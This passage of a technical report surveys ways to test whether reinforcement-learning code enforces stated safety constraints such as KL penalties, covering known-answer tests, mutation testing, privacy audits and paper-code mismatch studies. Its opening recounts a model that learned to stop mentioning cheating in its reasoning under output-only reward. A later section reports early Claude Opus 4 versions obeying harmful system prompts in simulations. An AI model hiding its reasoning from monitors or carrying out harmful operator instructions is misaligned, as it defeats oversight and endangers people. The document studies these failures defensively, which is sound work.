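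Some of this judgment depends on trusting OpenAI. Redwood Research saw an early draft, and OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing. But the review says the post would not convince a reader who suspected selective reporting.

Even perfect compliance with the invariance would leave the reasoning under some training pressure. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025) describes experiments in toy environments where the reward penalized a property of the output alone. When the reward penalized outputs that mentioned a form of cheating, the model also stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. This reward satisfied the invariance, but the same parameters produce the reasoning and the output, and the optimizer applies each response's advantage to its reasoning tokens as well.

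Redwood Research therefore warns against focusing too much on accidental grading, since this spillover and fine-tuning on older models' outputs may matter more. Those effects are a reason to test the finished model's reasoning separately, but leaks are still worth fixing because they add direct pressure and are comparatively easy to find. A developer who checks only the reward code can establish that the reward ignores the reasoning, but training may still have changed the reasoning in other ways.

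## Testing whether the code enforces the constraint

Altering a model's reasoning and comparing the rewards tests only one rule in one piece of code. A KL penalty passes through the sampler, the estimator, the mask, the average and the optimizer, and a fault in any of them can change the penalty, so a team needs several tests. The tests that need the fewest resources run before training, mostly on models small enough for someone to calculate the right answer.

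### Tests with known answers

The simplest test is to run the real training configuration before any update, when the policy is still a copy of the reference model. The KL divergence and the gradient of the penalty should both be zero. Every probability ratio should be 1, apart from rounding differences between the sampling and training engines.

This test catches a wrong reference checkpoint, dropout left on in one of the two models, and code that divides only the policy's outputs by the temperature. It also catches k1 used in the loss, because k1's gradient gives every sampled token a weight of 1 even when the models agree. But it misses a flipped sign or a β of zero, since a zero penalty stays zero whatever it is multiplied by.

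With a tiny model, a program can calculate a nonzero KL divergence exactly. Two ordinary tokens, an end-of-text token and a limit of four tokens allow only 31 possible responses, so the program can list them all and add up the divergence. It then runs the training code's estimator on the same responses and weights the results by the policy's probabilities. Both k1 and token-level k3 should match the exact value up to rounding. If they don't, the mask may be dropping the end-of-text token, or the code may be taking a mean where the specification has a sum. Repeating the comparison with responses from the real sampler reveals top-k or top-p settings.

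Code that computes the correct divergence can still produce the wrong gradient. *Finite differences* can check the gradient. The test moves a parameter slightly up and down, measures how much the exact divergence changes, and divides by the distance between the two parameter values. In the example with a policy of (0.9, 0.1) and a reference of (0.6, 0.4), moving the log-odds from 2.187 to 2.207 raises the KL divergence by 0.003225 nats. Dividing by 0.02 gives 0.161, which matches the true gradient. Code with k3 in the loss produces a gradient of 0.300, so it fails the test.

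The usual form of this test compares the automatic gradient of a function with a numerical gradient of the same function, and k3 would pass it. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) describes a library of checks for PyTorch models that includes this form as an option. On a fixed batch of nine A tokens and one B token, both gradients of k3 are 0.300, because automatic differentiation correctly differentiates the function it is given. This comparison finds mistakes in hand-written gradient code. To test a constraint, the numerical gradient has to be computed from the divergence in the specification, not from the loss in the code.

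On longer responses, the finite-difference test also includes the effect of early tokens on later divergence, so a token-by-token penalty will fail it. A team that chose such a penalty on purpose should compare the gradient with the token-level formula instead.

*Metamorphic tests* change the input in a way that should have a predictable effect. They don't require a known correct answer, so they also work on a full-size model. Adding 80 padding tokens should leave the KL divergence and the gradients unchanged, and so should splitting a batch into unequal micro-batches. Multiplying every reward by five should multiply the reward's part of the gradient by five. Under GRPO it has no effect because the code normalizes rewards, so the test would reveal the normalization to someone who knew only the stated objective.

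One of Gwardys's checks replaces an example in the batch with a copy of another and confirms that the outputs for the remaining examples stay the same. It found a bug in GCViT, an image classifier in the widely used timm library. The code repeated an array in the wrong order, so the predictions for one image depended on the other images in the batch. For GRPO's advantages, the test has to replace a whole group, because responses to the same prompt are supposed to affect each other. Metamorphic tests miss faults that affect both versions equally, such as a flipped penalty sign.

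### Training two tokens to a known optimum

The last test before the real run trains a tiny policy to convergence and compares it with the optimum, which is proportional to π_ref·exp(R/β). This test covers the reward, the penalty and the optimizer together.

Suppose the reference model gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Token A earns a reward of 0, token B earns 1, and β is 0.5. The weights at the optimum are 0.6·e⁰ = 0.6 and 0.4·e² = 2.956, so B's probability should be 2.956/3.556 = 0.831.

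The gradient shows why training should stop there. If q is the probability of B and θ is its log-odds, the objective changes at the rate

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=q(1-q)\,\big[1-\beta\,(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big].$$

This is zero when θ exceeds θ_ref by 1/β, which is 2 here. The reference log-odds are −0.405, so training should end at 1.595, which is again a probability of 0.831. Dividing the reward gap by the measured shift in log-odds gives the effective KL coefficient. These are the results for several versions of the code, starting from the reference model:

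| Code | Final probability of B | Effective KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, or k2 in the loss | 0.831 | 0.50 |
| k2 in the loss, subtracting the group's mean reward (groups of 16) | 0.813 | 0.53 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.762 | 0.64 |
| Reward divided by 5 before the penalty | 0.499 | 2.50 |
| k2 in the loss, with GRPO's full normalization (groups of 16) | 0.9993 | 0.13 |
| k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward, or a flipped penalty sign | Approaches 1 | No working constraint |

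A second run with a reward of 2 for token B can distinguish a wrong scale from a wrong divergence. If the code divides rewards by 5, the coefficient is 2.50 in both runs. If the loss uses k3, the code penalizes a different divergence, so the coefficient rises from 0.64 to 0.88.

The program can read the final probability directly from the model instead of estimating it from samples. Training still needs large batches and a small learning rate, or noise will move the end point. The test takes little computation, but with one-token responses it can't detect errors in masks, length averaging or communication between GPUs.

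### Planting faults to measure the tests

Code may pass a test suite only because the suite is weak. *Mutation testing* measures a suite's strength by adding known faults to working code and counting how many the suite detects. The table applies this idea to the tests above, on the assumption that the exact-KL and finite-difference tests use the 31-response model in a single batch and that the optimum test uses one-token responses.

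| Planted fault | Identical models | Exact KL | Finite differences | Padding and splitting | Known optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference checkpoint | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Penalty sign flipped | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| k1 in the loss | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Sampler always picks the top token | Sometimes | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught |
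| End-of-text token masked out | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Padding counted in the average | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Average of micro-batch averages | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Reward divided by 5 | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |

No test catches more than half of the faults. The "sometimes" result depends on whether the sampler reports the probabilities it actually used. If it does, the first probability ratios differ from 1.

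Gwardys did this on a larger scale with 17 kinds of silent bugs, including ignored attention masks, a learning rate of zero, and layers that train when they should be frozen. After freezing the tool's code, Gwardys tested the tool on 191 models from families not used to develop it. A detection counted only if the tool reported a failure on the faulty model and none on the healthy one.

| Method | Planted bugs detected | Healthy models that failed |
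|---|---|---|
| torchtest2 | 78% | 6% |
| Monitoring 100 training steps | 48% | 13% |
| The older torchtest checks | 40% | 24% |
| Overfitting a single batch | 22% | 0% |
| Running one training step | 0% | 0% |

Overfitting a single batch, a commonly recommended test, misses most of these bugs because the loss still falls. The 78% figure overstates how many real bugs the library would find. Of 28 PyTorch bugs reproduced from the programming forum Stack Overflow, only three were of a kind that a test of the model before training could catch. A team testing a KL constraint should therefore plant faults that have occurred in practice as well as those its tests were designed to catch.

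### Comparing separate implementations

When nobody can calculate the right answer, a team can run two independent programs on the same problem and compare the results, which is called *differential testing*. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) did this for five implementations of PPO (OpenAI's original Baselines and four popular libraries). They trained each implementation five times on each of 56 Atari games, with matching settings, for a total of 1,400 runs. They scored each run on a scale where random play gets 0 and a professional human tester gets 1.

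Half of the runs with Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and Baselines beat the human score, compared with fewer than 15% of the runs with RLlib and Tianshou. The three better implementations performed about equally overall but differed significantly on nine games. On Atlantis, Baselines averaged 2.09 million points, Stable Baselines3 averaged 0.88 million and CleanRL averaged 0.95 million.

Hundal and colleagues then read the code of the three better implementations and found three differences. Baselines allowed more than 108,000 frames per episode, while the other two stopped at that number. Giving Baselines the same limit reduced its Atlantis score to 0.85 million and removed the significant differences on three of the nine games. The libraries also clipped gradients with different functions, and only Baselines averaged gradients over several processes. Turning off either the clipping or the averaging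 did not remove the discrepancies.

After Hundal and colleagues reported the results, developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL found two more differences, in time-limit handling and value clipping, that might explain the other six games. Tianshou's developers traced their low scores to a misleading code example. The cause of RLlib's low PPO scores remained unknown and could still be a configuration mistake.

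To test whether such differences could change a published conclusion, they used a different implementation to repeat three experiments from a 2017 study of DDPG, another reinforcement learning algorithm. The original study found one best value for each of three settings on a simulated running task. In the new runs, the same batch size was best, but the preferred network size only tied with a smaller one, and the preferred reward scale was no better than the alternatives. This is good evidence that advice about settings may not transfer between libraries, but weaker evidence that the code caused each change, because the original results also came from a limited number of random runs.

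These experiments took about 10,000 GPU hours and measured game scores, not constraints. To test a KL penalty, a team can save one batch, load the same weights into two libraries and compare the KL value, advantages and final gradient. Hundal and colleagues note that testing individual functions takes fewer resources and makes faults easier to locate, but covers only functions that both libraries share.

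Two libraries can agree with each other without matching the formula. All five libraries that Liu and colleagues examined divided the PPO loss by response length, so comparing any two of them could have missed the error. Comparing a library with the two-token optimum avoids this problem because the optimum is calculated from the formula.

### Checking distributed training

Training on many GPUs introduces faults that can't occur on a single GPU. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu et al., 2025) tests for them by running the same training step on many GPUs and on one, then comparing the intermediate results. To estimate how large the normal rounding differences should be, it first runs the single-GPU version twice, with a tiny random change to the input the second time. In two detailed examples, bugs caused errors about 100 times the rounding unit of the number format, far above the normal differences.

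TTrace detected all 11 known bugs that its developers had reproduced from the training library Megatron-LM and a companion library, and found three new ones. With one of the known bugs, the loss curve took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to drift 3% from the correct one, while TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds. But TTrace would miss an error in model code shared by the two versions it compares.

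Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, address that weakness by using references that the code under test did not produce, such as the model's official release or an independent recalculation. Amazon uses their system. In September and October 2026, they checked three training frameworks with five recently released models and found 61 problems, 32 of which were silent. Comparing individual parts of the training process with a reference found 29 of the silent problems before any other method did. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed the checks for stable training.

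Some of these problems would directly affect a constraint. In one model, the loss mask omitted the token that ends a reply, so the model did not learn to stop. In another, splitting layers over eight GPUs gave some weights eight times the correct gradient. In a third configuration, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in an update stayed the same because the updates were too small for the number format.

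Wen and colleagues set the tolerance for gradient errors at four times the measured noise. The error was at most 3.44 times the noise in runs with no known defect, and at least 4.35 times in runs that failed because of a known defect. This margin is narrow, so the same threshold may not suit other models. If a tolerance could hide a fault, their system plants that fault, and the check passes only if the system detects it. A check that can't finish counts as inconclusive, not a pass. They tested ordinary training on example text, so a KL penalty would need its own reference calculation.

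### Watching the run

Some faults appear only after training has started. In 2022, Hugging Face used the DeepSpeed library to help train the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM. DeepSpeed was supposed to limit the size of the gradients on every GPU. For layers that each GPU stored in full, a bug applied the limit only on the first GPU, so copies that should have stayed identical diverged. The loss looked normal, and the developers did not notice the bug for ten days.

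*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents TrainCheck, a tool built to catch such faults with *runtime invariants*, rules that should hold at every step. TrainCheck records working example programs as they run, looks for rules that always hold in them, and checks those rules during a new run. For BLOOM, the rule was that copies of the same weights must stay equal. In a small reproduction, the clipping first took effect in the second step, and TrainCheck reported the fault in the third.

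TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one step. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient size together found two, and a tool that checks array shapes found one. TrainCheck's result depends on learning its rules from suitable example programs. When its developers picked five tutorial programs at random, the average detection rate on the 18 errors fell to 76%. With five or six related examples, fewer than 2% of rules raised a false alarm. Checking usually slowed realistic training by less than 2%.

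TrainCheck stores a short fingerprint of each array instead of its values, so it can check whether two arrays are equal but not whether a KL value is too large. It also derives its rules from existing code, so if every example program puts k1 in the loss, TrainCheck won't flag it.

A team has to write the rules for its constraint by hand. The reference model's fingerprint should change only when the specification says so, and every mask should include at least one token. The effective KL coefficient should stay within its stated range. Every safety example in a batch should contribute to the gradient that reaches the optimizer. If a rule is broken, the program should stop or at least alert someone, because a warning in a log may go unread for days.

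Faulty hardware can also break correct code. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) describes GPUs that pass general stress tests but silently calculate wrong results on particular training data. ByteDance's system replays the workload that failed, and it has dealt with 40 such incidents. Saving the batch and random seed when a rule fails makes such a replay possible.

### What formal verification can prove

A test covers only the cases that someone runs, while *formal verification* proves a property for every input within a mathematical model of the program. For large training runs, current tools mostly prove that a program split over many GPUs computes the same thing as the original. Wen and colleagues describe two examples. TrainVerify (2025) compares a parallel plan with the single-device plan, and Entangle (2026) compares a distributed model with its sequential version.

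In the presentation *TrainVerify*, Zulkifli says the first tool handles plans for up to 8,192 GPUs. The tool rules out incorrect communication, device assignment, partitioning and scaling in the plan, and catches scheduling errors through a separate analysis. It needs the training program as a graph, and users may have to add some information by hand. To keep the proof manageable, it shrinks the arrays, assuming that the model's operations are linear.

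Such a proof does not cover everything that runs. The TTrace paper rejects a similar approach because custom GPU routines could not be traced and because proving that complicated nonlinear formulas are equal can take too much computation. It also notes that a verified graph can still run on a faulty routine.

More importantly for a safety constraint, these proofs assume that the single-device program is correct. If that program has k1 in the loss, and so applies no constraint, TrainVerify can still prove that the version running on 8,192 GPUs is equivalent to it. Proving that the program matches the stated constraint would require a formal version of the KL objective, including its sampling distribution and gradient, and neither tool provides one.

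### Differential privacy and audits from outside

Privacy researchers have gone furthest in testing whether training code keeps a mathematical promise. *Differential privacy* limits how much one person's data can affect the result of training. Let M be a randomized training algorithm, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of outcomes S,

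$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

With ε = 0.21, one record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most 23%, apart from the small allowance δ.

The standard method, DP-SGD, computes a separate gradient g_i for each training example and replaces the batch's gradient with

$$\tilde g=\sum_i g_i\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\Big)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I).$$

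The first part, *per-example clipping*, shrinks any gradient longer than C to length C, so no example can move the sum by more than C. The second part adds random noise in proportion to C to hide whether any particular example was present. A proof then converts σ, the sampling method and the number of steps into ε and δ.

This guarantee is unusually easy to test without reading the code. A tester tries to tell from the finished model whether a given record was in the training data, and the tester's success measures how much the model leaks. Ignoring δ, if the guarantee holds, the rate of correct detections is at most e^ε times the rate of false alarms, so a higher ratio refutes the claim.

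In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues used this to test a published method that claimed ε = 0.21 on images of handwritten digits. They trained 100,000 models on the original data and another 100,000 with one mislabeled image added. Using only each model's loss on that image, an attacker correctly identified 4.922% of the models trained on it and wrongly flagged 0.174% of the others. After allowing for sampling error, they concluded that ε was above 2.79, with less than a one in ten billion chance of being wrong. The true limit on the ratio was therefore at least 16, rather than the claimed 1.23.

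The cause was a scaling error. The loss was an average over the batch, which divided each example's gradient by the batch size before clipping. The code divided by the batch size again when it calculated how much noise to add, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other code for differentially private training.

They also give a check that would have exposed this on a single batch. If one example can contribute at most s to the gradient, the gradient of a batch of B examples can't be longer than B·s, but in this code it was. The audit used 200,000 models, but about 1,000, or eight GPU hours, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

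### Assuming one kind of sampling and using another

Correct clipping and noise do not guarantee the stated privacy if the program chooses batches differently from the way the proof assumes. The usual proof assumes *Poisson sampling*, in which each example enters each batch independently with a fixed probability. Most programs instead *shuffle* the data and cut it into equal batches, because this is faster. Each example then appears exactly once per pass, so the batches without it can reveal something about which batch contains it.

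Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, calculated the difference for one pass of 10,000 steps with δ = 10⁻⁶:

| Noise σ | ε if batches are Poisson samples | ε if the code shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Below 1.96 | Above 10.99 |
| 1.3 | Below 0.031 | Above 0.26 |

The 2016 paper that introduced DP-SGD disclosed that it shuffled the data in practice but assumed independent (Poisson) sampling to simplify the analysis. Later users reported the stronger guarantee from that assumption without knowing how large the error was. *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) says that programs rarely use Poisson sampling, and *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) still treats shuffling as the practical case.

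Chua and colleagues' figures describe the worst possible gradients, which a real model may never produce. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, therefore audited trained models and found leakage up to four times the claimed ε. For a small image classifier with a claimed ε of 1, they measured 3.46 with batches of 100 and 0.96, which is within the claim, with batches of 1,000. The largest gaps required an attacker who could insert specially chosen gradients. Differential privacy promises protection against such attackers, though a defender could call them unrealistic.

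### Recent audits

Training thousands of models is impossible for a large system, so newer audits need fewer runs or inspect the code. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) estimates the leakage from one training run. Its audit detected all three errors planted in DP-SGD, one each in the clipping, the noise and the sampling rate. The claimed ε was 8, but the true values ranged from 12.12 to 21.98.

In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) run the program on two datasets that differ in one record and log what happens inside. On the second run, they replace the output of each noise-adding step with the logged output from the first. Everything calculated only from those outputs should then be identical in both runs. If a variable differs, private data has reached it by another route. They also measure how far the inputs to each noise-adding step differ and compare this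 with the limit declared in the code. They found 13 violations in 12 open-source libraries. Unlike an attack on the finished model, this method shows which line of code is responsible.

An audit's settings matter as much as its method. *SnapAudit* (2025) discusses code that uses the variance of the noise, σ², where it should use the standard deviation, σ. If σ is 2, the code adds noise with a standard deviation of 4, which is safe but more than necessary. If σ is 0.5, the standard deviation is only 0.25, which breaks the privacy guarantee. A team that tests only strict privacy settings, where σ is large, will miss the fault. Similarly, a team should test a KL penalty at the β, response length and number of GPUs of the real run.

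An audit can also raise a false alarm. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) shows that common statistical shortcuts can inflate the measured leakage and invalidate the measurement's formal guarantee. Since an audit gives only a lower bound on leakage, failing to find a violation may just mean that the attack was weak.

A KL constraint is harder to audit from outside. If a developer releases the weights of both the final model and the reference model, anyone can sample responses, estimate the divergence between the two models, and compare it with a stated limit. But they can't tell from this whether the penalty enforced the limit or training stopped early, and they can't confirm the value of β.

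## How often code and statement differ

Nobody appears to have measured how often training code departs from a stated safety constraint. The closest evidence comes from studies that compare research papers with their released code, and from faults that AI developers have disclosed in their own training. Mismatches turn up wherever people look closely, but there is no figure for how likely an unexamined training run is to have one.

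### Ninety-two confirmed mismatches

For *SCICOQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected mismatches between papers and their code. They searched GitHub for repositories that named a research paper and found 1,890 with at least one issue (a public report of a problem). A small language model picked 232 of the 10,636 issues as possible mismatches, and 59 remained after manual review. They also gathered 171 reports from researchers who had tried to reproduce published papers. GPT-5 extracted 132 candidates from these reports, and 65 remained after manual review. Two language models then checked all 124 against the papers and code, and Baumgärtner and Gurevych settled any disagreements. This left 92 mismatches in 72 papers, 42 from GitHub and 50 from the reproduction reports.

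About a quarter of the 92 discrepancies concerned the loss and another quarter the algorithm, the two places where a training constraint usually appears. In one, which resembles the 2019 sign error, the paper defines a penalty of min(ξ, 0)², where a negative ξ means that a constraint is broken. The code computes max(ξ, 0)², so it penalizes values that satisfy the constraint and ignores violations. In another, the paper describes accumulating gradients over several local updates, but the code exits the loop after one batch.

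The dataset omits many faults that would matter for a safety constraint. Baumgärtner and Gurevych exclude bugs unrelated to the paper's description, and they don't count a wrong default setting if the user can select the paper's value. A KL penalty that is off by default would therefore not count, even if someone forgot to switch it on and trained without it. Some repositories are reimplementations by other people, so their mismatches are not evidence about the code behind the published results.

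### Why these counts are not base rates

The GitHub search produced 0.03 mismatches per repository before the final check, while the reproduction reports produced 0.38 each, about twelve times as many. The papers were different, but much of the gap probably comes from effort. A GitHub user files an issue after running into a problem, whereas someone writing a reproduction report has reason to read the code closely. Half of the mismatches from reproduction reports were *paper omissions*, where the code contains an important step that the paper does not mention, compared with at most one in ten on GitHub.

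Baumgärtner and Gurevych had three language models look for further mismatches in 20 papers from their dataset, then checked the results by hand. Including those already known, the total was 129 mismatches, or 6.5 per paper, compared with 1.3 per paper in the original dataset. Of the confirmed mismatches, 76 were found by only one of the three models, so a fourth model would probably have found more. The 20 papers were in the dataset because they already had a known mismatch, so the average for papers in general may be lower.

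Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReproRepo*, show how much issue reports depend on who uses the code. They looked for reports of reproducibility problems, including crashes and missing files, for papers accepted at NeurIPS 2022, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2026. They found at least one for 1,149 papers, or about 9%. The share was 54% in the NeurIPS 2022 datasets and benchmarks track, but 9% in that year's main track and 5% at ICLR 2026. Datasets probably attract more users, and users had less time to try the code from the newest papers.

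Li and colleagues also examined 89 papers for which users had reported a single problem and an AI agent's top finding was a different one. All 89 findings had concrete support in the repository. Users may report only the first problem they find, or fix a problem in their own copy without telling anyone. A repository may therefore have no reports because it has no faults, because nobody uses it, or because its users didn't report the faults they found.

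Studies of training libraries have a different selection problem. Researchers chose the five libraries that divided PPO's loss by response length, and the five PPO implementations that Hundal and colleagues compared, because they are popular. Popular code gets more scrutiny than private code, which should lower its error rate, but programmers copy habits from one popular library to the next. Researchers are also less likely to publish a comparison that finds no discrepancy.

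### The nearest thing to a rate

*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started with all 188 repositories released by AutoSOTA, rather than with complaints. AutoSOTA is a research system in which AI agents write the code and the report. The researchers could not audit 92 of the repositories, mostly because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. A manual audit of the other 96 found at least one inconsistency between the report and the code in 28 (29%). If those 96 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be 21% to 39%. The missing audits add even more uncertainty, because the rate for all 188 could be as low as 15% if every unaudited repository was consistent and as high as 64% if none was.

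Reproducing a result was weak evidence that the code matched the report. Of the 33 repositories that reproduced their reported numbers, eight (24%) still had an inconsistency, compared with 32% of the 63 that did not reproduce theirs. That difference is small given the number of repositories.

The measured rate also depends on who does the counting. Shen and colleagues tested three automated auditors, all using GPT-5.4, against the manual audit. The accuracy scores they report imply the following figures:

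| Auditor | Repositories flagged | Inconsistent ones flagged | Consistent ones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual audit | 29% | Reference | Reference |
| ReAgent, their own system | 41% | 82% | 24% |
| Codex, a general coding agent | 69% | 68% | 69% |
| An adapted earlier auditing method | 98% | 100% | 97% |

Codex flagged consistent repositories as often as inconsistent ones, so its flags did not distinguish the two. Even across a thousand repositories, the share flagged would reflect Codex's tendency to flag code rather than how often code and statement differ. The manual audit may also have missed some faults, in which case some of the apparent false alarms were correct.

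These are agent-written projects that try to beat published scores, and the rate for human-written training code could be quite different. The best count for papers from recent AI conferences is in *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), whose detection system found 45 valid mismatches in 20 papers, an average of more than two per paper. However, the team selected the papers and doesn't report how many had no mismatches. In bioinformatics, *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 44 projects from recent journal issues and found that the most common cause of mismatches was a detail the projects' authors considered non-essential.

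Together, these studies make it likely that a substantial share of research repositories differ meaningfully from their papers. They don't support an estimate of how often this happens with safety constraints, because most of the mismatches have nothing to do with safety and the code that trains the largest models is private.

### Counting errors and counting runs

When training runs share code, the rate at which code and statement differ depends on whether one counts programs or runs. Suppose that, of 100 training runs, 60 use the same library and 40 each use their own program. The library has one error, and four of the other programs have one each. Five of the 41 programs, or about 12%, then contain an error, but 64 of the 100 runs are affected. Fixing the library would remove only one of the five errors but would reduce the number of affected runs from 64 to four.

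The DeepSpeed bug was an error of this kind. It weakened the baselines in several papers, and Limozin and colleagues name seven more methods whose baselines may need the same check, so counting a library's bugs would understate the damage. Counting its users would overstate it, because the bug appeared only under certain settings and many DeepSpeed users may not have been affected. Finding out whether the bug affected a particular run requires checking that run's configuration.

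A developer deciding where to look for faults needs the number of distinct errors, while someone deciding how far to trust an unexamined model needs the share of affected runs. That share can change suddenly when a popular library releases a new version.

### How well language models find mismatches

Checking thousands of runs by hand is impractical, so any large survey would probably rely on language models. Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave 22 models a paper and its code and asked them to list the discrepancies. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, each found 46.7% of the 92 real mismatches. Both found 60% of the mismatches from GitHub but only 36% of those from reproduction reports.

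Paper omissions, where the code includes a step the paper never mentions, were the hardest mismatches to detect. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 42% of them, compared with 63% of the cases where the code lacked a described step and 56% of those where the code did something different. The test set combined real mismatches with 543 that GPT-5 had planted in working code. A paper's description can serve as a checklist for the code, but it doesn't cover steps the paper omits. Many of the faults that weaken a KL penalty would be paper omissions, such as an undocumented division by a standard deviation or by response length.

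Long inputs made detection worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 64% of the mismatches when the relevant code appeared within the first 32,000 tokens of its input, but 37% when some of it came after the first 131,000. The code for a constraint that involves a trainer, a sampling engine and a distributed optimizer can easily be spread over more than 131,000 tokens.

Liu and colleagues designed Dude, a system of cooperating agents, to address both weaknesses. Some agents extract claims from the paper and look for them in the code. Others pick out important implementation choices in the code and check whether the paper mentions them. Where the paper's wording is vague, a paper agent and a code agent exchange clarifications for up to two rounds, so that the code agent does not report a conflict based only on its own guess about what the paper meant. Filters remove choices that papers would not be expected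 to describe.

| Method | Mismatches found, GPT-5.4 | Precision | Mismatches found, DeepSeek-V4 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 58.7% | 91.5% | 52.2% | 84.2% |
| Several agents without negotiation or filters | 75.0% | 74.2% | 73.9% | 76.4% |
| Dude | 80.4% | 93.7% | 75.0% | 93.2% |

The gain was largest for paper omissions, averaging 28.5 percentage points across four models. With GPT-5.4, Dude used only 7% more tokens than a single agent. Liu and colleagues did not run the full comparison on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 because of the cost, and these stronger models may already do better.

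The 80% figure probably overstates the share of unknown mismatches Dude would find, because people had already noticed every mismatch in the test and the dataset's final check favored those that language models could confirm. The precision figures leave out valid findings that the dataset does not list. On the 20 recent papers, where people and a language model judged the findings, precision was again 94%, but nobody knows how many mismatches Dude missed.

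Li and colleagues tested newer models on the broader task of predicting, without running the code, which problems users had reported for ICLR 2026 papers. GPT-5.5's top ten findings included the exact problem in 25.4% of cases and a related one in another 33%. Claude Opus 4.7 identified the exact problem in 21.7%. GPT-5.5 did worse on code that runs but produces a wrong number than on visible faults such as missing files. A weakened safety penalty would usually be a fault of the harder kind, which is a reason to combine code reading with numerical tests.

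### A safety dataset left out by accident

Developers' disclosures are the only public evidence about the largest training runs. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic describes early versions of the model that obeyed harmful *system prompts*, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. When a system prompt told them to act as a shopping assistant for illegal markets, these versions ordered fentanyl and stolen identity information in simulated environments and tried to find weapons-grade nuclear material. They also complied almost every time in tests that told them to run deceptive applications, such as one selling sham medical products.

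While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It does not think this was the sole cause, and fixing the behavior took several changes to the training. The final model obeyed such prompts very rarely. The case is good evidence that a component of safety training can go missing at a leading developer, but it does not show how much harm the omission did by itself.

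Anthropic found the omission because the behavior was conspicuous. If the other training data had produced mostly acceptable refusals, the missing dataset might have gone unnoticed. A much simpler check would have caught it before training by comparing the planned datasets with those the program loads and confirming that each one contributes examples.

The omission and the later reasoning-exposure incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI show that faults in safety training have reached frontier runs more than once. Comparing developers by their disclosures is much harder, because a company that searches its old runs and publishes the results will report more faults than one that never searches. A developer that reports no faults may have none, may not have looked, or may have decided not to publish. The fault rate also can't be calculated from the disclosures, since no developer reports how many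 constraints it checked and found to be working.

### A study that would give a rate

A useful study would draw a random sample from a list of runs rather than a list of known problems. The list could cover every reinforcement learning run in one year that had a stated constraint and produced a released model. Researchers would record the library, version and configuration of each sampled run, so that they could count both distinct errors and affected runs. For private models, an auditor would need confidential access to the developers' job records, because developers who chose the sample themselves could leave out the worst cases.

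Someone who has not seen the code should then use the public statement to write a checkable specification for each run. If the statement leaves something open, such as the units, the study should record it as unspecified. Otherwise the checkers could fill the gap with whatever the code does and conclude that the statement and the code agree.

Two people would check each run independently, without knowing who developed it. They would use the numerical tests as well as reading the code. Some of the programs would be control copies with planted faults, and others would be copies already verified as correct. The controls measure the checkers' *sensitivity*, the share of faulty programs they flag, and their *specificity*, the share of correct programs they pass. The true rate p then follows from the share a that they flag:

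$$p=\frac{a+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

In the study of agent-written repositories, ReAgent flagged 40.6% of them, with a sensitivity of 82.1% and a specificity of 76.5%. The formula gives 0.171/0.586, or 29%, which matches the manual audit exactly because the error rates come from the same repositories. The example still shows how far a raw count can be from the true rate. For Codex, the denominator is about −0.01, so the formula would be useless.

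If the true rate is near 30%, about 81 independent runs would be enough to estimate it to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. But runs that share a library tend to be right or wrong together, so more are needed. With m sampled runs per library and a correlation of ρ between them, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For ten runs per library and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 3.7, and the required sample is about 300 runs.

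The results should include the size and direction of each gap, since a penalty at 95% of its stated strength and one at 5% both count as mismatches. They should also separate disclosed approximations from undocumented choices and bugs. Runs that nobody could check should be reported separately, and the mismatch rate should be calculated twice, first assuming they all passed and then assuming they all failed. If developers refuse access to half the runs, these two rates will differ by 50 percentage points, even if the other half are checked perfectly.
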